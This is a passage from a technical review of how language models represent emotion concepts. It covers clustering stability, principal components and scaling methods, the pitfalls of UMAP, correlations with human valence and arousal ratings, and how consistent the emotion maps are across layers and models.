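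Over 50 random starts on Gemma, the index between runs averaged 0.686, with a minimum of 0.467. The index counts pairs of words, so a single word that leaves a family of 24 breaks 23 pairs. With families of these sizes, 0.686 means that about 72% of the pairs that share a family in one run also share one in another. If words moved independently, about 15% of them (some 26 words) would have to change family to produce this figure, which is less than the third of assignments that Hollowell describes as reshuffling. The least stable words were "infatuated", "paranoid", "mortified", "embarrassed", "restless" and "bored".

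The same 50 runs had an average agreement of 0.660 with Claude's partition, almost as high as their agreement with one another. The run in the table was less typical, at 0.547. Most of its differences from Claude could have come from the random start, so they are weak evidence that the two models group emotions differently.

Hollowell also measured cohesion, the share of a word's ten nearest neighbours by cosine that belong to its own family. It averaged 0.756, compared with about 0.12 if the families were unrelated to the cosines. A family's size can limit its score. Weary Lethargy ("droopy", "sleepy", "sluggish" and "tired") scored only 0.28, the lowest of the ten families, but each of its words has just three fellow members, so the highest possible score is 0.3. Stunned Astonishment has 12 words and could have reached 1, so its score of 0.45 indicates a loose family. Hostile Anger scored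 0.95. In a later study of six Gemma 2 models, including this one, Hollowell found cohesion between 0.71 and 0.76 and average agreement between random starts of 0.66 to 0.72.

K-means groups vectors by straight-line distance, not cosine. Hollowell apparently left the vectors at their original lengths. If so, two words with a high cosine can end up in different clusters because one vector is much longer. Scaling every vector to length 1 first prevents this.

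### Principal components and multidimensional scaling

Principal components show gradual variation, which a partition into families cannot show. A word's position on a component is the dot product of its vector with the component's direction. In Gemma, the first component ran from "terrified", "hysterical" and "frightened" to "optimistic", "kind" and "cheerful", and the second from "nostalgic", "serene" and "depressed" to "playful", "outraged" and "indignant". Claude's components had similar extremes. Both research teams interpret the two axes as valence and arousal, partly because the axes correlate with human ratings. Either end of an axis can be called positive, so Hollowell fixed the signs in advance with words such as "cheerful" and "furious".

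The first two principal components preserve at least as much of the variance as any other flat projection. Projecting onto a plane can shorten the distance between two words but never lengthen it. Any two words are therefore at least as far apart in the full space as they are on the plot, and even words that coincide on the plot may be very different.

Multidimensional scaling starts from a table of distances and looks for points on a plane that reproduce them. Russell used it on the piles of emotion words that his students made. To use it on cosines, we first have to convert them to distances. If $\hat a$ and $\hat b$ are two concept vectors scaled to length 1, the squared distance between them is

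$$\lVert\hat a-\hat b\rVert^2=\lVert\hat a\rVert^2+\lVert\hat b\rVert^2-2\,\hat a\cdot\hat b=2\,(1-\cos(a,b))$$

The classical version of the method multiplies these squared distances by −1/2 and then subtracts averages until every row and column adds up to zero. The constants cancel, and an entry of the new table is

$$b_{ij}=c_{ij}-\bar c_i-\bar c_j+\bar c$$

where $c_{ij}$ is the cosine between concepts $i$ and $j$, $\bar c_i$ and $\bar c_j$ are the averages of their rows in the cosine matrix, and $\bar c$ is the average of the whole matrix. These entries are the dot products of the unit vectors after subtracting their mean. Principal component analysis of the unit vectors also subtracts their mean and extracts its axes from the same dot products, so the two methods give the same picture, apart from possible mirror images. de Bodt and colleagues note that this equivalence holds for ordinary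 straight-line distances in general. As a result, anyone with a published cosine matrix can plot the principal components of the length-normalised vectors without access to the model.

The method must treat 2(1 − cosine) as a squared distance. Many programs offer 1 − cosine as a "cosine distance", and using it as an ordinary distance exaggerates large gaps relative to small ones. For example, two pairs of unit vectors with cosines of 0.98 and 0.5 are 0.2 and 1 apart, a ratio of 5, but their cosine distances are 0.02 and 0.5, a ratio of 25.

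Scaling the vectors to length 1 leaves the cosine matrix unchanged but can change the principal components, because a vector's influence on the axes grows with the square of its length. In the four-emotion example, joy and sadness have the longest vectors. Joy is pleasant and slightly aroused, and sadness is unpleasant and calm, so at the original lengths the first component leans 14 degrees from the valence axis, with its pleasant end towards high arousal. It carries 70% of the variance. When all four vectors have length 1, fear and anxiety count as much as joy and sadness. The first component then leans 16 degrees the other way, with its pleasant end towards calm, and carries 61% of the variance.

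Vector lengths vary less in Gemma than in this example. Around the layer Hollowell analysed, their standard deviation was 22% of the mean, so a vector one standard deviation longer than average has about 2.4 times as much influence on the axes as one that is one standard deviation shorter. Pleasant emotions tended to have longer vectors (length and position on the first component correlated at 0.41) and therefore somewhat more influence. Hollowell seems to have computed the components from vectors at their original lengths, so they may not match a picture drawn from the cosine matrix alone.

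### What a two-axis picture leaves out

In Gemma, the first three components accounted for 26.7%, 13.4% and 11.6% of the variance. A plot of the first two therefore shows 40% of the variance and, on average, leaves out 60% of the squared distance between two words. For Claude, Sofroniew and colleagues label the first two axes 27% and 14% in their figures, although one caption gives 26% and 15%.

Leaving out the third component loses almost as much of the variance as leaving out the second would. In Claude, the arousal axis was a mix of these two components, in proportions that varied by layer. A plot of the first two components could therefore look different from one layer to the next even if the cosines barely changed.

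Hollowell also calculated the participation ratio, which estimates how many directions effectively share the variance. It would be 1 if a single component accounted for all the variance, and k if k components shared it equally. It was 6.9 for the 2-billion-parameter base model and 8.4 for the 27-billion-parameter one. By this measure, a two-axis plot is only a rough summary of even the smallest model, and it summarises the largest less well.

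The plot's shape can also mislead. De Bodt and colleagues warn that multidimensional scaling can produce horseshoe shapes with no scientific meaning, so a curved row of emotion words does not by itself establish a circumplex. The words should at least fill the rest of the circle too. In Gemma, they occupy all four quarters, which contain, in order around the circle, "outraged" and "nervous", "playful" and "excited", "loving" and "hopeful", and "depressed" and "sullen".

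### Why distances in a UMAP plot are not measurements

Both teams also drew their families with UMAP, a popular program for plotting data in two dimensions. UMAP links each point to its nearest neighbours in the full space, then arranges the points on the page by pulling linked points together and pushing points in general apart. It is designed to keep neighbours together but not to reproduce longer distances. De Bodt and colleagues, who include one of UMAP's creators, say that the distance between two clusters on such a plot does not indicate their distance in the data. The fear family may therefore appear closer to anger than to sadness even if its cosine similarity to sadness is higher.

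UMAP can also make groups look more separate than they are. In a plot of 3,450 human genotypes, de Bodt and colleagues found tight clusters by ancestry, and they warn that a child of parents from different continents may appear inside one cluster instead of between two. Principal components showed a more continuous pattern, with people of mixed ancestry between the groups. Similarly, a UMAP plot could place nostalgia, which is both pleasant and sad, wholly in one family of emotions.

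Short distances and cluster sizes are also unreliable. *EmbedOR* (2025) found that UMAP, applied to images of handwritten digits and clothing, placed some pairs of points far apart even though they were close in the original data. *Sailing in high-dimensional spaces* (2024) lists as a known problem that clusters of vastly different sizes take up the same amount of space in the plot. *Assessing and improving reliability of neighbor embedding methods* (2024) traces severe distortions to discontinuities, where a small change in the data can make a point jump to another part of the plot, a problem that principal components do not have.

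Hollowell calls the UMAP plot illustrative only and computed the families from the full vectors, so distortions in the plot cannot affect the families. "Infatuated" appears well away from its family on the plot, but that distance would prove little without the cosines.

### A checklist for building and reporting a map

Some of these recommendations come from the twenty that de Bodt and colleagues give for flat layouts of any kind, and the rest are specific to concept vectors.

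- Name the model, the layer, the word list, the baseline and the source of the texts. In *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (2026), van der Ben and colleagues compared emotion vectors from different sets of stories and found that the link between the second component and arousal depended strongly on the set.
- Publish the full cosine matrix and the length of every vector, so that others can redraw the map with or without length normalisation.
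- State the linkage behind the order of the rows.
- Cluster the full vectors, never the points of a flat layout, and explain the choice of k.
- Run k-means from many random starts. Report the average and lowest adjusted Rand index, and list the words that change family.
- Give cohesion together with its chance level and the highest value that the family sizes allow.
- Report the variance shares of at least three components, and say whether the vectors had length 1. Draw both axes to the same scale.
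- For a UMAP plot, give the software version and settings, leave out the axis ticks, and report how many of each word's nearest neighbours in the full space are still its neighbours on the page.
- Check any pattern that first appeared in a picture against the cosines themselves, preferably with vectors from new texts.

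## How closely emotion maps match human ratings and judgements

Sofroniew and colleagues describe the arrangement of Claude's emotion vectors as consistent with psychological studies of people. A map can resemble human psychology in three ways, each of which needs separate evidence. Its main axes may follow people's ratings of how pleasant and how arousing each emotion is. Its families of emotions may match the categories people sort emotions into. Its table of cosines may match people's judgements of how similar each pair of emotions is. Nearly all the published evidence concerns the axes. Researchers have judged the families by eye, and nobody appears to have compared emotion cosines with human judgements of pairs.

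A map can match human ratings of valence and arousal and still get the similarity between particular emotions wrong. For example, it could place afraid and angry too close together, as Russell's circle does.

### The main axes and human word ratings

The usual benchmark is a set of ratings that Russell and Mehrabian published in 1977. They had 300 people rate 151 emotion terms on scales between opposite adjectives, the method of Osgood and colleagues, and gave each term a score for pleasure, arousal and dominance (the sense of being in control). Sofroniew and colleagues extracted vectors from Claude Sonnet 4.5 for 171 words, 45 of which are among the rated terms. They computed principal components from all 171 vectors and correlated the positions of these 45 words with the human scores. The first component correlated with pleasure at 0.81 and the second with arousal at 0.66.

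Hollowell repeated the procedure on Gemma 2 27B and found correlations of 0.72 for valence and 0.67 for arousal. To see how much these depend on which words had ratings, Hollowell resampled the 45 words 10,000 times. The 95% intervals ran from 0.54 to 0.85 for valence and from 0.48 to 0.80 for arousal. Claude's correlations lie inside both intervals, so they are not evidence that Claude's map is closer to human ratings than Gemma's. None of 5,000 random reassignments of the ratings to the words produced a correlation as high as Gemma's on either axis, so Gemma's correlations are unlikely to be due to chance. The two axes also separate valence from arousal, since the first component's correlation with arousal was only −0.13 and the second's with valence was −0.02.

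In a later study, Hollowell ran the same test on six Gemma 2 models. All twelve correlations were statistically significant, but those for arousal varied far more than those for valence.

| Model | Valence | Arousal |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.81 | 0.66 |
| Gemma 2 2B, base | 0.71 | 0.50 |
| Gemma 2 2B, instruction-tuned | 0.76 | 0.36 |
| Gemma 2 9B, base | 0.72 | 0.58 |
| Gemma 2 9B, instruction-tuned | 0.78 | 0.55 |
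| Gemma 2 27B, base | 0.72 | 0.67 |
| Gemma 2 27B, instruction-tuned | 0.77 | 0.58 |

Using more stories would barely make these figures more precise. When Hollowell resampled the stories instead of the words, the correlations had standard deviations of about 0.003 for valence and at most 0.023 for arousal.

If the 45 rated words are typical of all 171, human ratings account for about a fifth of the variance in Gemma's vectors through the first two components. The correlation of 0.72 means that the ratings account for 52% of the variance along the first component, which carries 27% of the variance in the vectors, so they account for 14% of the total. The same calculation gives 6% for arousal and the second component. The axis test does not assess the remaining variance.

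In Gemma, 93 of the 171 emotion words fall on the unpleasant half of the first component, so Hollowell also tested whether the model places emotions further towards the unpleasant end than people do. The test used NRC-VAD, a large lexicon of crowdsourced word ratings that covers 161 of the words. Based on those ratings, 101 of the 161 would be expected to fall on the unpleasant half, but only 88 did, and the typical word was almost exactly where its rating implied. The surplus of unpleasant words therefore comes from the word list and not from the model.

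### Why arousal is the less stable axis

A principal component keeps its direction only if its variance differs clearly from that of its neighbours. Let two components carry variances $\lambda_2$ and $\lambda_3$, and suppose that a change in the word list introduces a covariance $\varepsilon$ between the positions on them. The components then rotate within their plane by an angle $\theta$, where

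$$\tan 2\theta=\frac{2\varepsilon}{\lambda_2-\lambda_3}$$

In Gemma 2 27B, the second and third components account for 13.4% and 11.6% of the variance. A covariance between them equal to 0.9% of the variance would rotate them by about 23 degrees. The same covariance between the first and second components, whose variances differ by 13.4 percentage points, would rotate those by less than 4 degrees.

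Such a rotation matters because human arousal ratings correlate with both the second and the third component. Hollowell found that the best combination of the two had a correlation of 0.75 with the ratings, against 0.67 for the second alone, which implies a correlation of roughly 0.34 for the third. Rotating the axes by 23 degrees would change the second component's correlation to about 0.5 or about 0.75, depending on the direction, without changing how much information the vectors contain about arousal.

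This instability bears on an apparent contradiction between studies. In *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs*, Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) extracted vectors for 27 emotions using GoEmotions, a collection of Reddit comments that people had labelled by emotion. The first component in Llama 3.1 8B correlated with valence at up to 0.89, but no single component correlated with arousal above 0.54. They obtained the valence and arousal scores by asking the model itself to rate the 27 labels.

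Hollowell attributes the difference to the number of emotions. When the components were refitted on random sets of 27 emotions, the median correlation between Gemma's second component and arousal fell from 0.67 to 0.43, with correlations for the middle half of the sets ranging from 0.19 to 0.65. Sun and colleagues also subtracted a neutral average, but this cannot explain the difference because they centred the vectors again before computing components.

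Set size is probably not the whole explanation, however. When Hollowell fitted components on the 45 rated words alone, arousal moved to the third component in all six Gemma 2 models, but its correlation there was still between 0.67 and 0.77. Small sets therefore explain why arousal leaves the second component better than they explain why Sun and colleagues, who checked all the components, found none that captured it. Larger sets also don't reliably return arousal to the second component. It was there in five of the six models when components were fitted on the 161 words in NRC-VAD, but in only two when they were fitted on 126 words from another lexicon. The choice of words may matter as well as their number.

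Sun and colleagues recovered arousal by combining components. They used ridge regression, which finds the weighted sum of components that best predicts a set of ratings while penalising large weights. The result correlated with the models' own ratings at 0.87 in Llama and at 0.79 and 0.81 in two Qwen3 models. When they used human ratings instead, the correlations rose to 0.95, 0.83 and 0.87. Hollowell obtained a correlation of 0.89 for Gemma with a similar fit.

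These figures can't be compared with the correlation of a single component, because a regression with many components can fit almost any ratings of a few words. Without a penalty, a regression on $k$ components explains on average $k/(n-1)$ of the variance in random ratings of $n$ words. For ten components and 27 words that is 38%, a correlation of about 0.62. Sun and colleagues' results also give direct evidence that 27 words leave the arousal axis poorly determined. They fitted one arousal axis to human ratings and another to the models' own ratings. Both fit well, but the cosine between them was only guaranteed to be above 0.65 across layers, which allows angles of up to 49 degrees. For valence the cosine was always above 0.90.

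Sun and colleagues ran a stricter test by applying the fitted axes to 44,728 words from NRC-VAD that were not used in the fit. The correlations peaked at 0.71 for valence and 0.23 for arousal. They suggest that arousal depends on context that a single word does not provide. For example, "shaking" could describe a reaction to terror, laughter or cold. If so, the low arousal correlation results from testing single words rather than from a missing arousal axis, but the experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations.

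The match also depends on the texts used for extraction. *Where Do Models Find Happiness?*, by van der Ben and colleagues, had two models, Apertus-8B and Gemma-4-E4B, each write nine stories for each of 171 emotions, and then extracted vectors from both models with each set of stories. At the best layer, the correlation with human valence ratings was between 0.72 and 0.83 in all four combinations. The best correlations for arousal were 0.17 and 0.21 with Apertus's stories, but 0.45 and 0.41 with Gemma's. Both models did better on arousal with Gemma's stories, so the difference is not due to each model doing best with its own stories. Van der Ben and colleagues suspect that Gemma's stories vary more in intensity, but they did not test this. The arousal correlations with Apertus's stories are close to what chance could produce, because a correlation over about 160 rated words has a standard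 error of about 0.08 and each value is the highest from more than 30 layers.

The correlation with human ratings can change from one layer to the next. In the base version of Gemma 2 2B, the arousal correlation was 0.50 at layer 17 and 0.66 at layer 18. In the 27B model, it changed sign several times before settling at layer 27. The valence correlation was far steadier, and it is already present in the table of starting vectors. Hollowell therefore counts valence as replicated in Gemma but not arousal, even though the arousal correlation was almost identical to Claude's.

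### Human-written text and a second language

Most of these vectors come from English stories that language models wrote, so the axes could reflect how models depict emotions in fiction. In *Emotions Where Art Thou*, Reichman, Avsian and Heck (2025) compared synthetic text with human writing. They paired neutral sentences with synthetic rewrites that expressed an emotion, and extracted the main axes along which the activations varied. Then they ran five models on eight datasets of text that people had labelled by emotion. The datasets covered English and five other languages, and included tweets, news headlines, Hindi short stories and German plays from the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries. Averaged over layers and datasets, the cosine similarity between an emotion's direction in human-written text and its direction in synthetic text ranged from 0.84 to 0.93 across models.

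That result supports the idea that the directions carry over from one kind of text to another. It is weaker evidence about the distances between emotions, because Reichman and colleagues aligned the two spaces by linear regression, and a linear map can stretch and shear a space as well as rotate it. Stress-1, their measure of how much the distances differed, averaged 0.38 in the base version of Llama 3.1 8B. The usual limit for an acceptable flat layout is 0.2, although Reichman and colleagues argue that this limit does not apply in high-dimensional spaces. According to Hollowell, the leading axes in Reichman and colleagues' work resemble valence and dominance, so arousal was not the second axis there either.

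The comparison of English with Chinese used a different kind of direction, called a feature. Features come from a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Many features respond to something a person can recognise. In *AI shares emotion with humans across languages and cultures*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) chose up to ten words associated with each of 26 emotions, such as joy, separately in English and Chinese. The features that these words activated in a Gemma model and a Llama model formed an emotion space for each language. For one Gemma dictionary, the English space contained 8,249 features and the Chinese space contained 7,947.

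They then trained decision-tree models to predict human ratings of 13,915 English and 11,310 Chinese words from the features, and tested them on held-out words. Features common to both emotion spaces predicted the ratings about as well as the entire dictionary did, and clearly better than features outside both spaces. Models trained on ratings in one language also worked on words in the other, though less well than on words in the same language. Valence was again easier to predict than arousal.

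Wu and colleagues provide the best evidence that the match with human ratings extends beyond English. But decision trees can combine features in any way that helps the prediction, so accurate predictions show only that the information is present, not that emotions with similar ratings have similar directions. The three-dimensional maps in the same study show gradients of valence and arousal, but the program that drew them used the emotion labels as a guide, so some grouping by emotion is unsurprising.

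### Families and human categories

Testing whether the families match human judgement would require a human grouping of the same words and a score for the agreement, such as the adjusted Rand index. Sofroniew and colleagues judged that Claude's ten families align well with intuitive taxonomies of emotion, but they did not calculate a score. Hollowell calculated a score for the agreement between Gemma's families and Claude's, but two models could agree closely with each other and still group emotions differently from people.

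*Too Categorical to be Human* (2025) compares how language models and people distinguish emotion concepts, using the models' answers rather than their activations. The models' concepts were more discrete than people's and stayed more consistent when the form of the question changed. For each of 15 emotions, different models also agreed with one another more than random groups of human raters did. This gives some reason to expect concept vectors to be similarly tidy, but does not establish that they are. A score for how well the vectors' emotion families match human groupings would be hard to interpret without knowing how well one person's grouping agrees with another's. Russell's students sorted 28 emotion words into piles, producing the kind of data that could supply both figures.

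### The whole table of pairs

The claim that a cosine matrix reproduces how people organise emotions is about pairs of emotions. The axis test does not settle it, partly because the choice of baseline does not affect the test's result. Principal component analysis subtracts the mean of the vectors, so if the vectors keep their original lengths, a neutral baseline and a grand-mean baseline give the same correlations with human ratings, however much the cosines differ. Human judgements of pairs could help to decide which baseline better models human similarity.

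Choi and Weber (2026) come closest to such a test in *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models*. They asked Gemma 2 9B and Mistral 7B to name the emotion in GoEmotions comments and kept the activations from correct answers. For each pair of emotions, they trained a classifier to tell the two apart and used its accuracy as the distance between them. Their main findings also held with distances based on cosines. They used multidimensional scaling to turn the distances into a two-dimensional map, then rotated and rescaled it to fit human ratings of valence and arousal for the 17 emotions that had them. Compared with 2,000 shuffles of the labels, the fit was better than chance in 36 of Gemma's 42 layers and 17 of Mistral's 32.

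The test by Choi and Weber starts from the whole table but reduces it to two dimensions before comparing it with the human data, which are also ratings of single words. The test therefore cannot detect whether people find guilt and fear less alike than their valence and arousal suggest.

Hollowell compared the full table of 14,535 cosines with a table from outside the stories, though not one of human judgements. For every pair of emotions, this second table recorded how strongly the two vectors' activations rose and fell together across 831,703 tokens of existing text. The two tables correlated at 0.907. Part of this agreement follows from the mathematics. If $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the activations, the correlation between the readings of two unit vectors $v_i$ and $v_j$ is

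$$\frac{v_i^\top\Sigma\,v_j}{\sqrt{(v_i^\top\Sigma\,v_i)(v_j^\top\Sigma\,v_j)}}$$

which equals their cosine whenever the activations vary equally in all directions. The result is good evidence that the cosines describe how the vectors behave on other text, but people's judgements do not enter into it.

*Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) compared representations of objects derived from language models with human odd-one-out judgements, in which a person sees three things and picks the one least like the other two. The study used the representations to predict these choices and counted the failed predictions separately for each dimension of meaning that had dominated a judgement. Kozlowski and Boutyline also compared a whole table of cosines with human data, but their directions were rating scales such as soft–hard.

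Collecting relatedness judgements for emotion words would be practical. In *A Flexible Method for Behaviorally Measuring Alignment Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (2024), each participant used a slider to rate the relatedness of all 2,211 pairs of 67 object words, one pair at a time. The 45 emotion words with Russell and Mehrabian's ratings make only 990 pairs. Researchers could correlate the average rating for each pair with its cosine, which is a form of representational similarity analysis. A significance test should shuffle words rather than pairs, because pairs that share a word are not independent. For example, the same vector for "afraid" is used in 44 pairs. The correlation between two halves of the raters would show how much agreement to expect from any model. The most informative figure would be the correlation that remains after removing the effect of differences in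 valence and arousal, because a map of valence alone would already separate joy from fear and grief.

### Disputes over the human side of the comparison

Psychologists disagree about whether valence and arousal are the right standard. Cowen and Keltner (2017) collected people's reports of how more than 2,000 short videos made them feel. They identified 27 kinds of emotion that blend gradually into one another, and found that categories captured the reports better than valence and arousal did. Under Barrett's theory of constructed emotion (2017), people construct each instance of fear from bodily feeling and learned concepts, so instances vary widely with situation and culture. A single vector for fear would then average over instances that may have little in common.

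These disputes limit what a good axis correlation can support, but the correlation is still informative. People can rate how pleasant and how arousing a word is whichever theory of emotion is correct, and the model's main axes follow those ratings. The first two components carry only about 40% of the variance in models' vectors, so the vectors are not two-dimensional. Cowen and Keltner's results are therefore a reason to test more of the map, not to expect a mismatch. One obvious dimension to test is dominance, which Russell and Mehrabian also measured and which separates anger from fear. Hollowell leaves open whether Gemma's third component follows it.

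Studies also disagree about the shape of the arrangement. Sun and colleagues report a circle, like Russell's. Choi and Weber find a V, with neutral at the point and arousal rising towards both the pleasant and the unpleasant end, and note that recent work in psychology supports this shape. Sun and colleagues measured circularity by fitting a circle and dividing the points' average distance from its centre by the standard deviation of those distances. The ratio was 4.1 for Llama 3.1 8B, 3.1 for Qwen3-8B and 2.8 for Qwen3-14B. Points spread evenly over a filled disc would score 2.8, so only the Llama result is clearly a ring.

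The choice of words may contribute to the disagreement. A full circle needs emotions that are both strongly pleasant and very calm. GoEmotions has no label for calm or serenity, while the list of 171 words includes "serene" and "peaceful". With all 171 words in Gemma 2 27B, Hollowell found only a weak tendency towards a V, with a correlation of 0.24 between distance from the middle of the valence axis and the second component.

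The benchmark is small, nearly fifty years old and entirely in English. Its size and age are less of a concern because the second component of Gemma 2 27B also correlated with arousal in larger, newer sets of ratings, at 0.64 across the 161 words found in NRC-VAD and at 0.50 in another modern lexicon. Wu and colleagues' Chinese ratings partly address the language limitation, but no study has repeated the axis test with emotion words, stories and raters all from another language. Translating the 171 words would not be enough, because the list would still omit emotion words that have no English equivalent.

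Tversky's *Features of Similarity* (1977) raises a problem for any comparison between human similarity and angles. His participants judged North Korea to be more similar to China than China was to North Korea. In his model, the similarity of $a$ to $b$ depends on the features they share and on the features that only one of them has:

$$s(a,b)=\theta f(A\cap B)-\alpha f(A\setminus B)-\beta f(B\setminus A)$$

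Here $A$ and $B$ are the two sets of features, $f$ measures how salient a set is, and $\theta$, $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are weights. If the distinctive features of the thing being compared count for more ($\alpha>\beta$), a thing with few distinctive features is more similar to a thing with many than the reverse. People might likewise judge irritation to be more similar to rage than rage is to irritation. The cosine is the same in both directions, so at best it can match the average of the two judgements.

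The usual ways of collecting human data cannot show how much the order of two emotion words affects how similar people judge them to be. Sorting words into piles records only whether two words are in the same pile, so it has no order to compare. In *A Flexible Method for Behaviorally Measuring Alignment Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*, people saw each pair in one order only, while the language models rated both orders. If researchers collected both orders from people and the differences were small, averaging the two ratings would lose little information.

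The same vectors can give an asymmetric measure if their lengths are used. Dividing $a\cdot b$ by $\lVert b\rVert^2$ gives the amount of $b$ in $a$, and dividing by $\lVert a\rVert^2$ gives the amount of $a$ in $b$. For the invented vectors fear = (−3, 4) and anxiety = (−8, 6), these are 0.48 and 1.92. But the asymmetry depends entirely on which vector is longer, and Hollowell advises against reading length as the intensity or importance of an emotion.

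Tversky also found that people's similarity judgements depend on what else is being compared. People asked which of three countries was most like Austria were more likely to choose Hungary when the other two were Sweden and Norway than when they were Sweden and Poland. Cosines relative to the grand mean are somewhat like human judgements in that they also change with the rest of the set. In a fair comparison, raters would therefore see the full list of emotions used to compute the grand mean before judging any pair.

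## Whether the same map appears across layers, models and extraction methods

Every match between emotion vectors and human ratings comes from one model, one layer and one method of extracting the vectors. If a different model, layer or method produced a different map, the match would be weak evidence about language models in general. Published figures for the agreement between two maps range from 0.02 to 0.999, and much of that variation depends on what the researchers kept the same.

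### Comparing tables instead of vectors

Researchers cannot compare fear vectors from two models coordinate by coordinate, because each model's axes are arbitrary. The vectors may also differ in length, with 2,304 coordinates in Gemma 2 2B and 4,608 in Gemma 2 27B. Two of the invented vectors from the introduction are fear (−3, 4) and joy (4, 3). If a second model had the same arrangement rotated 90 degrees counterclockwise, its fear vector would be (−4, −3) and its joy vector would be (−3, 4). Comparing coordinates would then match the second model's joy with the first model's fear, even though both models arrange the concepts identically.

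Rotating a whole set of vectors together doesn't change the angles between them. Representational similarity analysis (RSA), a method from neuroscience, relies on this. It builds a table of pairwise similarities for each of two systems and measures how closely the tables agree, so the systems don't need to share coordinates.

Suppose model A has two dimensions, with the vectors fear (−3, 4), anxiety (−8, 6) and joy (4, 3), and model B has three, with fear (2, 1, 2), anxiety (2, 2, 1) and joy (1, −2, 2).

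| Pair | Cosine in A | Cosine in B |
|---|---|---|
| Fear–anxiety | 0.96 | 0.89 |
| Fear–joy | 0 | 0.44 |
| Anxiety–joy | −0.28 | 0 |

Three measures of agreement between the two columns give different scores. Spearman's rank correlation is 1 because it uses only the order of the pairs, which is the same in both models. The ordinary (Pearson) correlation also depends on the spacing and is 0.95. The cosine between the columns, treated as two vectors of three numbers, is 0.86. It is lower because B's cosines are higher on average, and a cosine, unlike a correlation, does not subtract the averages first.

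Jeong compares tables of cosines using the rank correlation, while Sofroniew and colleagues and Hollowell use the cosine. The choice matters little here. With 171 emotions and the grand mean as the baseline, the cosines in each table average close to 0, so replacing the cosine with Pearson's correlation changed Hollowell's layer-by-layer figures by at most 0.00004. For one pair of models, Jeong reports a rank correlation of 0.81 and a Pearson correlation of 0.84.

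Three pairs of concepts would fall in the same order by chance one time in six. Jeong's 21 categories form 210 pairs, and the 171 emotions form 14,535.

### Layers of the same model

Sofroniew and colleagues compared the emotion tables of 14 evenly spaced layers from the middle of Claude Sonnet 4.5. They describe the structure as relatively stable, particularly from the early-middle layers to the late ones, but show the comparison only as a heat map, without numbers. Hollowell compared all 46 layers of Gemma 2 27B with layer 31, two-thirds of the way through the model, and also counted how many of each emotion's ten nearest neighbours matched those at layer 31.

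| Layers | Agreement with layer 31 | Neighbours in common, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0–11 | 0.887 | 6.93 |
| 12–21 | 0.898 | 7.09 |
| 22–26 | 0.978 | 8.82 |
| 27–34 | 0.999 | 9.76 |
| 35–40 | 0.998 | 9.55 |
| 41–45 | 0.949 | 8.47 |

Even where agreement is 0.89 (middle column), three of every ten nearest neighbours change (last column). Some of the agreement between nearby layers comes from the architecture, because each layer adds to the residual stream rather than replacing it. Layers 27 to 34 therefore do not provide eight independent confirmations of the same map.

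The sharp rise seen at layers 22 to 26 occurs at a different depth in some models. In a later study, Hollowell looked for the first layer whose agreement with the table at two-thirds depth reached 0.97 and stayed there for three layers. It was layer 23 of 46 in both the base and the instruction-tuned 27B model, but layer 7 of 26 in the 2B models and layer 9 or 10 of 42 in the 9B models. Size may not be the cause, because Google trained the 27B model from scratch and the two smaller ones by distillation, using a larger model's predictions.

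In the 27B models, the link between emotion vectors and the words for those emotions also strengthens at layer 23. Hollowell projected each emotion vector onto the model's output vocabulary of 256,000 tokens and recorded the rank of the emotion's own word. In the base model, the median rank was about 25,500 at layer 21 and about 6,300 at layer 23. This measure does not use the angles between emotions, so it is some evidence that the rise in agreement reflects a real change in the model. However, whether the two changes coincide depends on the rank chosen as a threshold, since the median did not enter the top 1,000 until layer 29.

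The last few layers are a special case. In base Gemma 2 27B, agreement among seven layers sampled from the second half of the model averaged 0.949, compared with 0.992 to 0.993 in the other five Gemma 2 models. Leaving out the final layer raised the 27B average to 0.994. Hollowell extracted the vectors again with two different random seeds, and the final layer differed from the others both times. This layer also accounted for the apparent effects of model size and instruction tuning on stability in two of the study's planned comparisons.

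*Where Do Models Find Happiness?* found different patterns in two other models. It compared layers using linear centred kernel alignment (CKA), which is the cosine between two tables of dot products after centring, so it depends on the vectors' lengths as well as their angles. In Apertus-8B, the table was stable from layer 2 to 11 and from layer 22 to 31. Between these stretches, CKA fell as low as 0.33 with one set of stories and 0.58 with the other. In Gemma-4-E4B, the table changed gradually, and CKA was at least 0.73 between any two layers.

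In Gemma-4-E4B, the first principal component nevertheless lost its correlation with human valence ratings around layer 18 when the vectors came from Apertus's stories. A modest change in the variances can make another direction the first component while the angles between emotions barely change. Van der Ben and colleagues infer that the information about valence was still present. The vectors themselves can also change direction between layers while the table of cosines stays stable. Layers of one model share the same coordinates, so their vectors can be compared directly. In Apertus-8B, with its own stories, the valence directions from any two layers had an absolute cosine of at most 0.49. This could reflect a real change in direction or noise in the estimates.

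### Different models reading the same texts

For the six Gemma 2 models, Hollowell compared tables between base and instruction-tuned versions of one size and between different sizes. Agreement was between 0.9917 and 0.9964 in all nine comparisons. To find out how much of the small shortfall from perfect agreement was sampling error, Hollowell redrew each emotion's 1,200 stories at random with replacement and recomputed the table, 1,000 times per model. In every model, 95% of the pairs of redrawn tables agreed at 0.9976 or better. The differences between models are therefore small, but larger than the sampling of stories would produce. Emotion tables from a 2-billion-parameter model and a 27-billion-parameter model, both read at two-thirds depth, are much more alike than tables from an early and a late layer of the 27-billion-parameter model.

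Hollowell also tested whether the vectors of one model predict those of another. If $a_i$ is the vector for emotion $i$ in the first model and $b_i$ the vector in the second, the test looks for the rotation $Q$ and the single scaling factor $s$ that minimise

$$\sum_i\lVert s\,Qa_i-b_i\rVert^2,\qquad Q^\top Q=I$$

When the second model is at least as wide as the first, the condition on $Q$ ensures that $(Qa_i)\cdot(Qa_j)=a_i\cdot a_j$, so the map preserves every angle. It can only rotate, reflect and resize the whole arrangement. The fit can therefore be good only if the angles in the two models already match.

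Hollowell fitted each map on four-fifths of the emotions, applied it to the rest, and checked whether each predicted vector was closer to the emotion's own vector in the second model than to any of the other 170. This was true for all but one of the 2,565 predictions across fifteen pairs of models. When mapping from the smallest base model to the largest, the median cosine between predicted and actual vectors was 0.972.

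Retrieval remained perfect when Hollowell left out a whole family of emotions at a time, so placing a held-out word such as "afraid" does not depend on having fitted the map with near-synonyms such as "scared" and "frightened". The match also involves more than valence and arousal, since 96.5% of the predictions still succeeded with the two leading axes removed from every vector.

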